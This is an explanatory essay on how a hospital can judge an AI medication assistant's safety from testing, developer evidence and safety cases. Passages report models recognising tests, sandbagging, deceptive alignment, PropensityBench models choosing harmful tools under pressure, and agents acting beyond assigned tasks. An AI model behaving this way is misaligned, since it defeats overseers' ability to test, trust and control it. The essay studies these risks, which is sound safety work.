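After 300 clean tests, the managers still can't rule out about 1,000 harmful answers a year. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. If two pharmacists each spent ten minutes reviewing every answer, they would spend 10,000 hours in total.

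The upper limit is a cautious figure rather than a forecast. The uniform prior treats every possible rate as equally likely before testing. With that prior, the expected rate after 300 clean tests is 1/302, which would mean about 330 harmful answers a year.

A single failure makes the target much harder to reach. One harmful answer in 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 tests with no further failures.

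Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. If the hospital wrote 60 questions about patients on blood thinners and every answer was safe, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers to such questions would be 4.9%. At 500 such conversations a year, up to 24 could still go wrong.

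### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that the testers recognise every harmful answer.

Tests are not independent if they tend to pass or fail together. Suppose the hospital made its 300 questions by writing 30 and rewording each into ten versions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each family and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 questions would count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to about 1.9%. If all ten versions of each question always passed or failed together, the 300 would count as only 30, with an upper limit of 9.5%. Kaur describes the correction as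 an approximation.

Repeated runs cause a similar problem. In its model card for Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't state how many were harmful. Kaur points out that a reader therefore can't work out what share of the responses were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

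Software failures can also come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons. One mistake may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more, or the surroundings may present a series of difficult inputs, as when a self-driving car meets sudden bad weather. They calculated the least confidence that an assessor who doubts the tests are independent could justify. In some scenarios, a series of tests without failures justified less confidence than a series with some. The likely reason is that the successes in a clean series might all be linked, whereas isolated failures are evidence that results don't come in runs.

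They also found that assuming tests are independent is sometimes harmless. But Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The hospital can reduce correlation between tests by starting each one in a fresh conversation and writing separate questions instead of many versions of a few.

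If the tests don't represent real use, the limit applies only to the kinds of question the hospital tested. Suppose 2% of patients write in a language that the test left out. Every one of those patients could get a harmful answer, adding 2,000 harmful answers a year, and the 300 tests could still be clean. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use unless something links the test questions to the real ones.

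Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This difference is a reason not to apply the benchmarks' results to patients, though it doesn't make them worse tests of misuse, since attackers don't write like ordinary users.

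Scoring errors raise the limit too. If the pharmacists or their automated judge recognise only 70% of harmful answers, 300 apparently clean tests leave a rate of up to 1.4% possible, instead of 1%. If they always miss one kind of harm, the tests put no limit on how often it occurs. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The hospital's managers should ask the developer similar questions about any clean result.

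### What a clean result is worth as evidence

The managers might also ask how much a clean result should change their minds. Kaur, in a preprint from the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, answers with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. We multiply the odds of the first hypothesis before the test by this ratio to get its odds afterwards.

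Kaur compares a higher harm rate with one half as large. For *n* clean tests, the ratio is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^*n*

If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 300 clean tests give a ratio of 0.22. Managers who thought the two rates equally likely should now assign the higher one a probability of 18%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer harms, and its last column shows Kaur's figures for a tenfold change in the odds.

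| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after 300 clean tests, starting from 50% | Clean tests that cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 18% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 46% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49.6% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 49.96% | 460,514 |

If 1% of answers were harmful, we would expect three harmful answers in 300, so finding none is evidence that the rate is lower. If the rate were one in 10,000, we would find none 97% of the time, and at half that rate 98.5% of the time. Finding none therefore hardly helps us tell those two rates apart.

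Public benchmarks are far too small to test reliably for the rarer harms. A model that gave harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, and at one in 10,000 it would have a 95% chance. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical maximum. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests with no harmful answers can't halve the odds that it is the true rate.

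A single failure can be less alarming than it seems. If the hospital found one harmful answer in 300, the probability of the 1% rate would fall from 50% to about 31%, because we would expect three at that rate. For the comparison between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the same failure would raise the probability of the higher rate to 66%. Kaur concludes that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. A clean result does change the probability more, but when the harm is common enough, both results make the lower rate more likely. The pharmacists should still investigate the failure, since they may be able to fix its cause.

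How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the managers think that opening an unsafe service would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. They should then open only if the odds that the service is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If they start from even odds, and an unsafe service has a failure rate of 1% while a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, they need 915 tests with no failures. If the rates are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, they need 92,097.

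The developer's evidence can reduce these numbers by changing the starting odds. If that evidence justified starting odds of 1 to 10, the hospital would need only 458 clean tests for the 1% case.

The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and much of it is decades old. Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the two rates. If the managers compared a 1% rate with an assistant that never fails, a tenfold change would take about 230 tests, half the number in the table.

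### Adversarial tests that discriminate

So far the tests have been *passive*, meaning the testers choose the questions in advance and record the answers. A red team adapts its search as it goes, so one campaign may provide much more evidence than one question.

Kaur imagines a campaign that would find harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it found nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable would be 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Reaching the same ratio with passive prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if unsafe systems caused harm on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000.

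The campaign is valuable because it distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones. If it succeeded against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing would still be two thirds as likely for an unsafe system as for an acceptable one. Five campaigns like that would provide less evidence than this one does. Measuring the attack success rate only on unsafe systems can't distinguish the two kinds of campaign.

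These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a published method. The hospital could estimate the first by planting faults. It might remove the instruction to ask about other medicines from some copies of the assistant, then see how often the red team finds a dangerous answer in them. It could estimate the second with copies it already has good reason to trust. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so this exercise might overstate the campaign's reliability.

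Kaur counts a whole campaign as one test, even if the red team sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the replies to the earlier ones. The hospital would have to start again with a different person to get a second independent test.

The comparison with 4,400 prompts is also limited. A test campaign that finds no failures could make the managers much less worried about a particular fault, but it would not let them estimate the number of harmful answers per year, as questions drawn from ordinary use would.

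### Estimating rare outputs

A language model can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

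Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so they used *importance sampling*, a statistical method for estimating rare events:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so that harmful answers become more common.
2. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marks which ones are harmful.
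3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Among 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 would contain that answer, each with a weight of one thousandth. These weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would most likely not include the harmful answer at all.

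Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method also worked for invented facts and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although they tested only 20 questions for each.

They then had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Running one question 10,000 times can therefore estimate the probability of a harmful answer very precisely for that wording but poorly for the next patient's. The hospital should usually test different questions instead of repeating the same one, but it should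 also repeat the most dangerous questions.

A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can't use the method, because it requires the model's weights. The developer could use it, but would have to include the hospital's instructions and leaflets in the prompt. The method also depends on the judge's accuracy. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful and the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber harmful answers by about ten to one.

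The unsafe version must also make the same mistakes as the original. A version altered to comply with criminals might never give patients a wrong dose, which would make the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason before answering. They used fixed sets of prompts and suggest modeling ordinary users' questions in future work.

### Adding the developer's tests to the hospital's

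Suppose the developer reports two harmful answers in 20,000 health conversations. The managers could ignore this result because the conversations took place elsewhere, add the conversations to their own 300 as if they were local, or count each one as a fraction of a local conversation.

Let the developer have *k*₀ failures in *n*₀ tests, and the hospital *k* failures in *n*. The weight *a* lies between 0, which ignores the developer's tests, and 1, which counts them in full. With the uniform prior, the estimated harm rate is

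(1 + *a k*₀ + *k*) / (2 + *a n*₀ + *n*)

The 1 and the 2 come from the prior, which has the same effect as starting with one harmful and one harmless answer. Statisticians call this way of discounting earlier data a *power prior*. The table applies it to the hospital's 300 clean tests.

| Weight *a* | Local tests that the developer's 20,000 are worth | Estimated harm rate | Harmful answers expected a year | 95% upper limit a year |
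|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33% | 331 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.20% | 203 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.052% | 52 | 150 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.015% | 15 | 31 |

The test results are the same in every row, yet the estimate varies by a factor of 22. The estimate therefore depends more on how relevant the managers judge the developer's tests to be than on anything the hospital found. Russell's inequality does not help them choose the weight.

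The starting prior also matters when the hospital has few tests. Another common prior, which in effect starts with half a harmful answer and half a harmless one, would halve the estimate in the top row to 0.17%.

### Can the data choose the weight?

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single harm rate, it is

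*a* = 1 / (1 + 2*n*₀*D*)

*D* measures the gap between the developer's true rate *p*₀ and the hospital's true rate *p*:

*D* = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀/*p*) + (1 − *p*₀) ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*)]

If the two rates are equal, *D* is zero and the developer's tests should count in full. Suppose the developer's true rate is one in 10,000. If the hospital's rate is twice as high, the best weight for the developer's 20,000 tests is about 0.45. If it is ten times as high, the weight is 0.036, and the tests are worth about 720 local ones. Even an unlimited number of developer tests would then be worth only about 750 local ones, because running more tests would not reduce the difference between the two rates.

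Giving full weight to a large set of mismatched data can be worse than ignoring it. In one of Reznik's examples, the earlier data came from a process with a 30% success rate and the new data from one with a 50% rate. Counting 1,000 earlier observations in full produced a prediction error of 67.4 on his scale, compared with 3.2 at the best weight.

The formula is only a rough guide for the hospital. Reznik checked it numerically with rates between 20% and 50%, not with rare harms. It also requires an estimate of the gap between the two rates, although he shows that getting the weight wrong by a factor of two makes the result only slightly less accurate. Finally, it counts overestimates and underestimates equally, while the managers should worry more about underestimating harm.

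Some statisticians estimate the weight from the data by giving it a prior of its own. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that, as data accumulate, the weight goes to zero if the two datasets differ at all, and doesn't converge to one even if they agree fully. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds approximately the same for counts of successes and failures.

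In any case, 300 local tests are too few to determine how much weight the developer's tests should get when the harm is this rare. If the hospital's true rate were 0.5%, 50 times the developer's, there would still be a 22% chance that all 300 tests would find no harm. The managers might then conclude that the two sets of results agreed and give the developer's tests far too much weight.

### How to defend a weight

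Safety engineers face the same decision when they want to reuse a component that has worked well elsewhere. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, set three conditions for counting the earlier experience. The component must have worked in a similar and representative environment, someone must have been able to observe and record every failure, and someone must have recorded all of the component's use. They add that a repaired component is usually a different component.

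The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 after engineers reused a part in a changed environment. They took the guidance unit from the earlier Ariane 4 and tested it less because it had already been in use there. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways more strongly, which produced a number too large for the unit's software to handle.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence within eight seconds, which took practice. The fault had been in the software from the start, but the early operating record didn't include the behaviour that triggered it.

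To apply the three conditions to the developer's 20,000 conversations, the managers should ask how many were about medication, whether pharmacists checked the answers, and whether the count includes every test the developer ran. If the developer can't answer, a weight near zero is reasonable. The weight can also differ between situations, perhaps fairly high for questions about missed doses but very low where the answer depends on the hospital's own leaflets.

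If the hospital knows that its patients ask many more questions about drug interactions than the developer's tests include, it should adjust the developer's failure rate for that difference before giving it a low weight. A low weight alone reduces the tests' influence but still treats their failure rate as the best guess. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) similarly recommends asking experts how much a change of system or environment is likely to alter the failure rate. It warns that a large set of old data will slow the estimate's move to the correct new rate, so it may still be wrong when people need it.

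Sometimes there is good reason to think the new setting is no worse than the old one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, then calculate the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is compatible with this and their other assumptions. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure could replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios helped less and less.

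The hospital can't simply apply that ratio. Summer roads are plausibly easier than winter ones, but patients who take several drugs are plausibly harder to advise than the developer's average user. Unless managers can defend the "no worse" assumption, they can't justify running fewer tests.

Drug regulators have had to decide when a company may count earlier trials towards a new one. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers this practice. According to Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies would have to justify using the earlier trials and calculate in advance how often their method would lead to a wrong decision.

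The managers could do the same before they see any local results. Suppose they plan to open the service if the estimated harm rate is at most 0.1%, or 100 harmful answers a year. They should ask how often they would open it if the true rate were 0.5%. With a weight of 0.1, they would open after at most one failure in 300 tests, which would happen 56% of the time. With full weight, they would open even after 17 failures in 300, so the local test would almost never prevent opening. With a weight of 0.01, they would not open even after 300 clean tests.

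The managers can also work backwards from the decision by finding the weight that would bring the estimate down to 0.1%. With 300 clean local tests, that weight is about 0.039, which means counting 26 of the developer's tests as one of their own. The managers then only need to agree on whether they can defend a weight at least that high. If they can defend only 0.01, they need 818 clean local tests, and if they give the developer's evidence no weight, they need 998. To bring the 95% upper limit, rather than the estimate, down to 0.1% without relying on the developer, they need about 3,000.

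## Which risks can a deployer's own tests not settle?

If the hospital paid for 3,000 local tests and the pharmacists found no harmful answer, the managers could defend a claim about wrong doses. They would still know almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how it would behave as an unsupervised agent working on the hospital's records. On some such questions, a developer's general evidence is better than anything the hospital could produce.

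### Harms too rare or too dangerous to sample

If a catastrophic failure occurred once in ten million conversations, the hospital would expect to see it once a century. By the rule of three, it would need about 30 million tests without a failure to rule out that rate. A developer whose customers held a billion conversations a year would expect 100 cases a year and could find some of them by monitoring use. It could then warn every customer, including those that had seen nothing wrong.

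Some harms are too dangerous to test directly. Testers can't release a pathogen to check whether a model's instructions work, so they use safer stand-in tasks and infer the danger from the results. A deployer such as a hospital doesn't have the weapons expertise to choose good stand-ins. It also has little reason to pay for the work, because most victims of an attack would not be its patients.

Counting failures can also mislead when one failure causes others. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a post collecting researchers' views, Joshua Clymer describes a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. He imagines a model that turns hostile in one conversation and sends all its other copies the argument that persuaded it. Clymer thinks this would be very hard to rule out even by examining the model's internals, so a developer couldn't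 settle it by testing either. He suggests using a variety of models whose faults are unlikely to coincide. A hospital could do this on a small scale by having another company's model check the assistant's replies.

### Capabilities that a deployer cannot probe

To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, a process called *elicitation*. Strong elicitation may involve subject experts, many attempts, extra tools, further training and a version of the model without its safeguards. The hospital has only pharmacists and a commercial interface. If the model refused its request for a nerve agent recipe, the hospital would learn that the safeguards handled that wording, but not whether the model could produce the recipe without them.

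OpenAI's ordinary customers don't get its source code, training data or *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the outside assessors OpenAI has chosen may receive them, depending on the evaluation.

A customer that receives only a model's finished text, such as a hospital, also can't reproduce the developer's monitoring of the model's internal activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and the whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors.

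### Models that recognise a test

The hospital has an advantage over the developer because it can test its system with real patients' questions, which a model will probably find hard to tell from ordinary use. But to test for serious misconduct, the hospital would have to stage a temptation, perhaps by leaving a password in a document, and a model might recognise the set-up. Anthropic's investigators can look inside a model for signs of evaluation awareness, but the hospital can only observe its behaviour. If the model behaved well, the hospital could not tell whether it would also do so outside the test.

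An older experiment shows that this problem can arise without any intention to deceive. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) cites a computer simulation in which Charles Ofria tried to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The rates stayed level at first, then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying there, so they passed the test but copied quickly outside it.

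Korzekwa concludes that examining a finished AI does not reliably predict its behaviour in use. This applies to developers' tests as well as the hospital's, but a developer can at least measure the problem and act on it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits above which work must stop.

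### Agents that act beyond the planned cases

Suppose the hospital turned its assistant into an agent that could book appointments, send emails and update records. If the agent chose among ten actions at each of 20 steps, there would be 10^20 possible sequences. Most would be pointless or harmless, but the testers could try only a tiny fraction of the total, and only sequences they had thought of.

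Developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. ITPro reports that agents acted outside their assigned tasks in several incidents in 2026, some of which affected other organisations' systems.

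The developer's general evidence is therefore weak here too, and the hospital would do better to limit the agent's permissions. If the agent can't delete records, the testers don't have to foresee every way it might try.

### When a general claim transfers

A developer can sometimes argue that a model won't cause a particular harm because it lacks the skill to do so. Researchers call this an *inability argument*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a strong version of the claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If this is true, it applies to the hospital's use of the system too.

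The earlier formula for behaviour, *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), helps to explain why. Let *K*(*M*, *S*, *C*) be the level of dangerous capability that model *M* reaches with scaffolding *S* in context *C*. An inability argument puts a ceiling *T* on the highest level that anyone can reach:

max *K*(*M*, *S*, *C*) ≤ *T*

The maximum covers every *S* and *C* within a stated range, so if the hospital's system is within that range, its level can't exceed *T*. A rate of good behaviour is an average, so it doesn't set a ceiling for any one deployment.

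Testers can't try every combination of tools, documents and further training, so they have to argue that they gave the model more help than ordinary deployers would. If biologists trained a model further, gave it laboratory software and let it try hundreds of times, and the model still failed, adding a collection of drug leaflets is unlikely to make it succeed. The argument doesn't cover a deployment that adds a tool, a specialist document collection or further training that the testers did not allow for. It also weakens over time as people find better ways to use the same model.

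One example is Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon (the CB-2 threshold). If the claim is sound, the hospital can rely on it, because instructions about missed doses and leaflets about blood thinners don't supply that expertise. A vaccine company that connected the same model to protein-design software and its own unpublished research would first have to ask Anthropic whether the testers had used anything comparable.

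The hospital should still ask how good the argument is. Anthropic reasoned partly from the model's similarity to an earlier one, so a mistake about the earlier model could carry over. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, which would lead testers to underestimate its abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging among the subjects for which the company was still developing evaluations.

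Inability arguments work only for harms that take skill, so none could answer the hospital's main question about wrong doses, however thorough the elicitation.

### Why a rate of good behaviour does not transfer

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested what models choose to do when they have the means to cause harm. They wrote 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and *self-proliferation*, where a model copies or modifies itself without permission. In each task, they gave the model a safe tool and a harmful one, told it that both would achieve the same result, warned it not to use the harmful one, and described the consequences.

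The safe tool then returned errors whenever the model used it correctly, while the researchers increased the pressure to finish, for example by tightening the deadline or reducing resources. They scored each model on how readily it used the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure.

Changing only the tool's name could greatly alter the result. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when a harmful tool had a name like "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding name like "enable_direct_log_access_mode", although the tools' functions and warnings were the same.

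These scores don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work, where the safe tool usually functions. The models are also old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to names. But the experiment shows that a rate can change even when the model and the task stay the same. If a contractor named the hospital's tool for cancelling a prescription "tidy_medication_list", a developer's rate measured on tools with alarming names could be far too low.

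Training a model to refuse harmful requests also produces a refusal rate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups refusal across tested scenarios with inability, as limits that come from within the model, but it would be a mistake to treat the two as equally strong. A model that refuses may still be able to do the harmful task, and a reworded request or further training may get it to comply.

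As models improve, developers can less often argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards.

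### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out the reasoning for judging a system safe enough, so that others can challenge it. British regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties the reasoning to "a particular training or deployment context", so a safety case for a model in general would be incomplete.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, sketch a case for a frontier AI system, meaning one about as capable as the most advanced models. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the arguments and evidence below it. One branch deals with *CBRN* output, which is material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A writer could build that branch in five steps:

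1. State the claim. The top-level goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context.
2. Define the terms and the context. "Catastrophic impact" could mean large-scale, irreversible physical damage. The context could be public access through an API, or use within critical transport infrastructure.
3. Connect evidence to the claim. The argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence might show that filtering the training data reduced dangerous output, that red-teamers needed many hours to find a jailbreak, and that monitors catch harmful replies.
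4. List the assumptions. For example, the writers must have identified all the important hazards, and the red-teamers must be about as skilled as real attackers.
5. Name the *defeaters*, which are facts that would defeat the argument. A jailbreak that anyone could find in ten minutes would be one, and so would the theft of the model's weights.

The diagram gives the definitions and has a place to justify the list of hazards, but it does not set out assumptions and defeaters as fully as the last two steps require. It also has an "X" wherever a result should go, so it is a template for an argument and provides no evidence about whether any real model is safe. Its other branch covers *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Neither branch covers wrong doses, which would need their own branch.

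Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier safety case for giving evidence, but no argument, that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The missing argument matters when the claim is that a model is unable to do something, because a low score on hacking exercises shows a lack of skill only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers got the model's best performance. Someone has to write down both conditions before anyone can check them.

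They also object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after development and base them mainly on testers having found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their design, not merely because test flights don't crash. On this view, a safety case should begin before training and continue until the system is retired.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges as models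 become more capable.

OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI safely cover technical safeguards, management and incident investigation. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a useful incentive, because people who will be blamed for a bad argument have a reason to read it carefully.

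However, The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. Even a perfect safety case for training Astra would show the hospital only that OpenAI had contained the model during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that it reviews its protections separately for research, internal use and release to customers. The last category still groups a hospital with a games company.

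### Checking the assumptions locally

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through an example from the deployer's side. RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people, wants an AI agent to write some of its product code and has to consider whether the agent might secretly pursue aims of its own. The researchers start from a safety case that Google DeepMind published for this kind of risk, and treat it as covering one component of RobotCorp's larger system.

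RobotCorp could not simply adopt the developer's argument. The researchers withdrew the assurance about oversight they had inherited from it and redeveloped that part of the case. They also considered how long it takes to respond after detecting a problem, and what happens to code in products already sold, because switching off a coding agent does not remove its faulty code from a robot in a customer's factory.

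Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently give customers such component safety cases. The hospital would have to work out the assumptions from system cards and risk reports, then ask the developer to confirm them. It could check many of these assumptions without knowledge of weapons.

| Assumption behind the general argument | What the hospital can check | What to do if it fails |
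|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs the model that the developer tested | Compare the version in its logs with the system card, and ask the contractor about further training | Treat the developer's results as evidence about a different model |
| The system adds no important tools or documents | List every tool, document collection and permission | Remove the addition, or ask the developer to test with it |
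| The developer's safeguards operate on this interface | Get written confirmation, then send a harmless message that should trigger them | Change the interface or add a safeguard |
| Only the expected people can use the service | Try to get in without a patient's login | Repair the access controls |
| Somebody will respond to an alert | Raise a practice alert at night and time the response | Change the staffing or suspend the service at night |

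Suppose the argument needs all five assumptions and the managers are 95% confident of each. The doubts could add up, so their confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75%. If checks raised their confidence in four of the assumptions to 99%, that minimum would rise to 91%. If an assumption failed, the conclusion might still be true, but the general argument would no longer support it.

The hospital can't test every assumption in the safety argument. For example, if the argument assumes that nobody has stolen the model's weights, the managers have to rely on the developer or its auditors. They should record that they are doing so, so that if they hear of a theft they can quickly find the part of the argument it affects.

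The developer may also know nothing about a change the hospital makes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, as Californian and European law define them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI can hardly do this for a connection that a hospital's contractor added without telling OpenAI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for the method, excludes companies that build products on a model from its definition of "developers", so it gives nobody the job of writing the hospital's part of the argument.

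### Objections to safety cases

The most common complaint about safety cases is that they can create false confidence. Safety engineers use "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what an organisation has already decided to do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of defending a model. He would rather they collected evidence about its risks.

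Clymer replies that thinking about safety cases has improved his own understanding of the risks, including the rare failures described above. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger probably depends on who writes the case and what happens if it fails. The hospital could ask a pharmacist with no stake in the project to look for defeaters, and could give her authority to delay the opening.

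Greenblatt also worries about tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would change nobody's plans if they went badly. A safety case isn't serious if the managers can't name a result that would stop them from opening the service.

A written argument can also contain assumptions that nobody has examined. Safety engineers reply that writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. This is true of gaps that readers can recognise, but it helps less with hazards that nobody has imagined, and general-purpose agents may have many of these. OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model even though the company was looking for problems. A safety case for an agent therefore needs controls that limit unforeseen harm and a plan for revising the argument when something unexpected happens.

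Even assumptions that people have examined are often simplifications. Barrett and colleagues ask whether each one is "true enough" for the decision. The hospital might assume that the developer's filter is always on. That is true enough if requests fail whenever the filter is down, but not if they go through unchecked.

They also raise the newer problem that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody in the organisation understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. A hospital manager, for example, might have to predict which protections would remain if the contractor changed the interface. The researchers designed such tests but did not try them on anyone, so we don't know whether the tests would detect a manager who had only memorised the summary.

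Safety cases are also expensive, and there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Clymer believes developers could write comprehensive ones now, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. He thinks risk reports, in which companies describe the dangers they have observed, are more realistic in the near term. For a deployer, a frank risk report with a clear list of assumptions would be nearly as useful as a safety case.

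An anonymous expert quoted in the same post adds that safety claims may be easier to make about a system that contains a model than about the model itself, but that this is difficult for an AI developer. The hospital knows its own permissions, staff and patients, so it is better placed than the developer to make the safety claims about the system.
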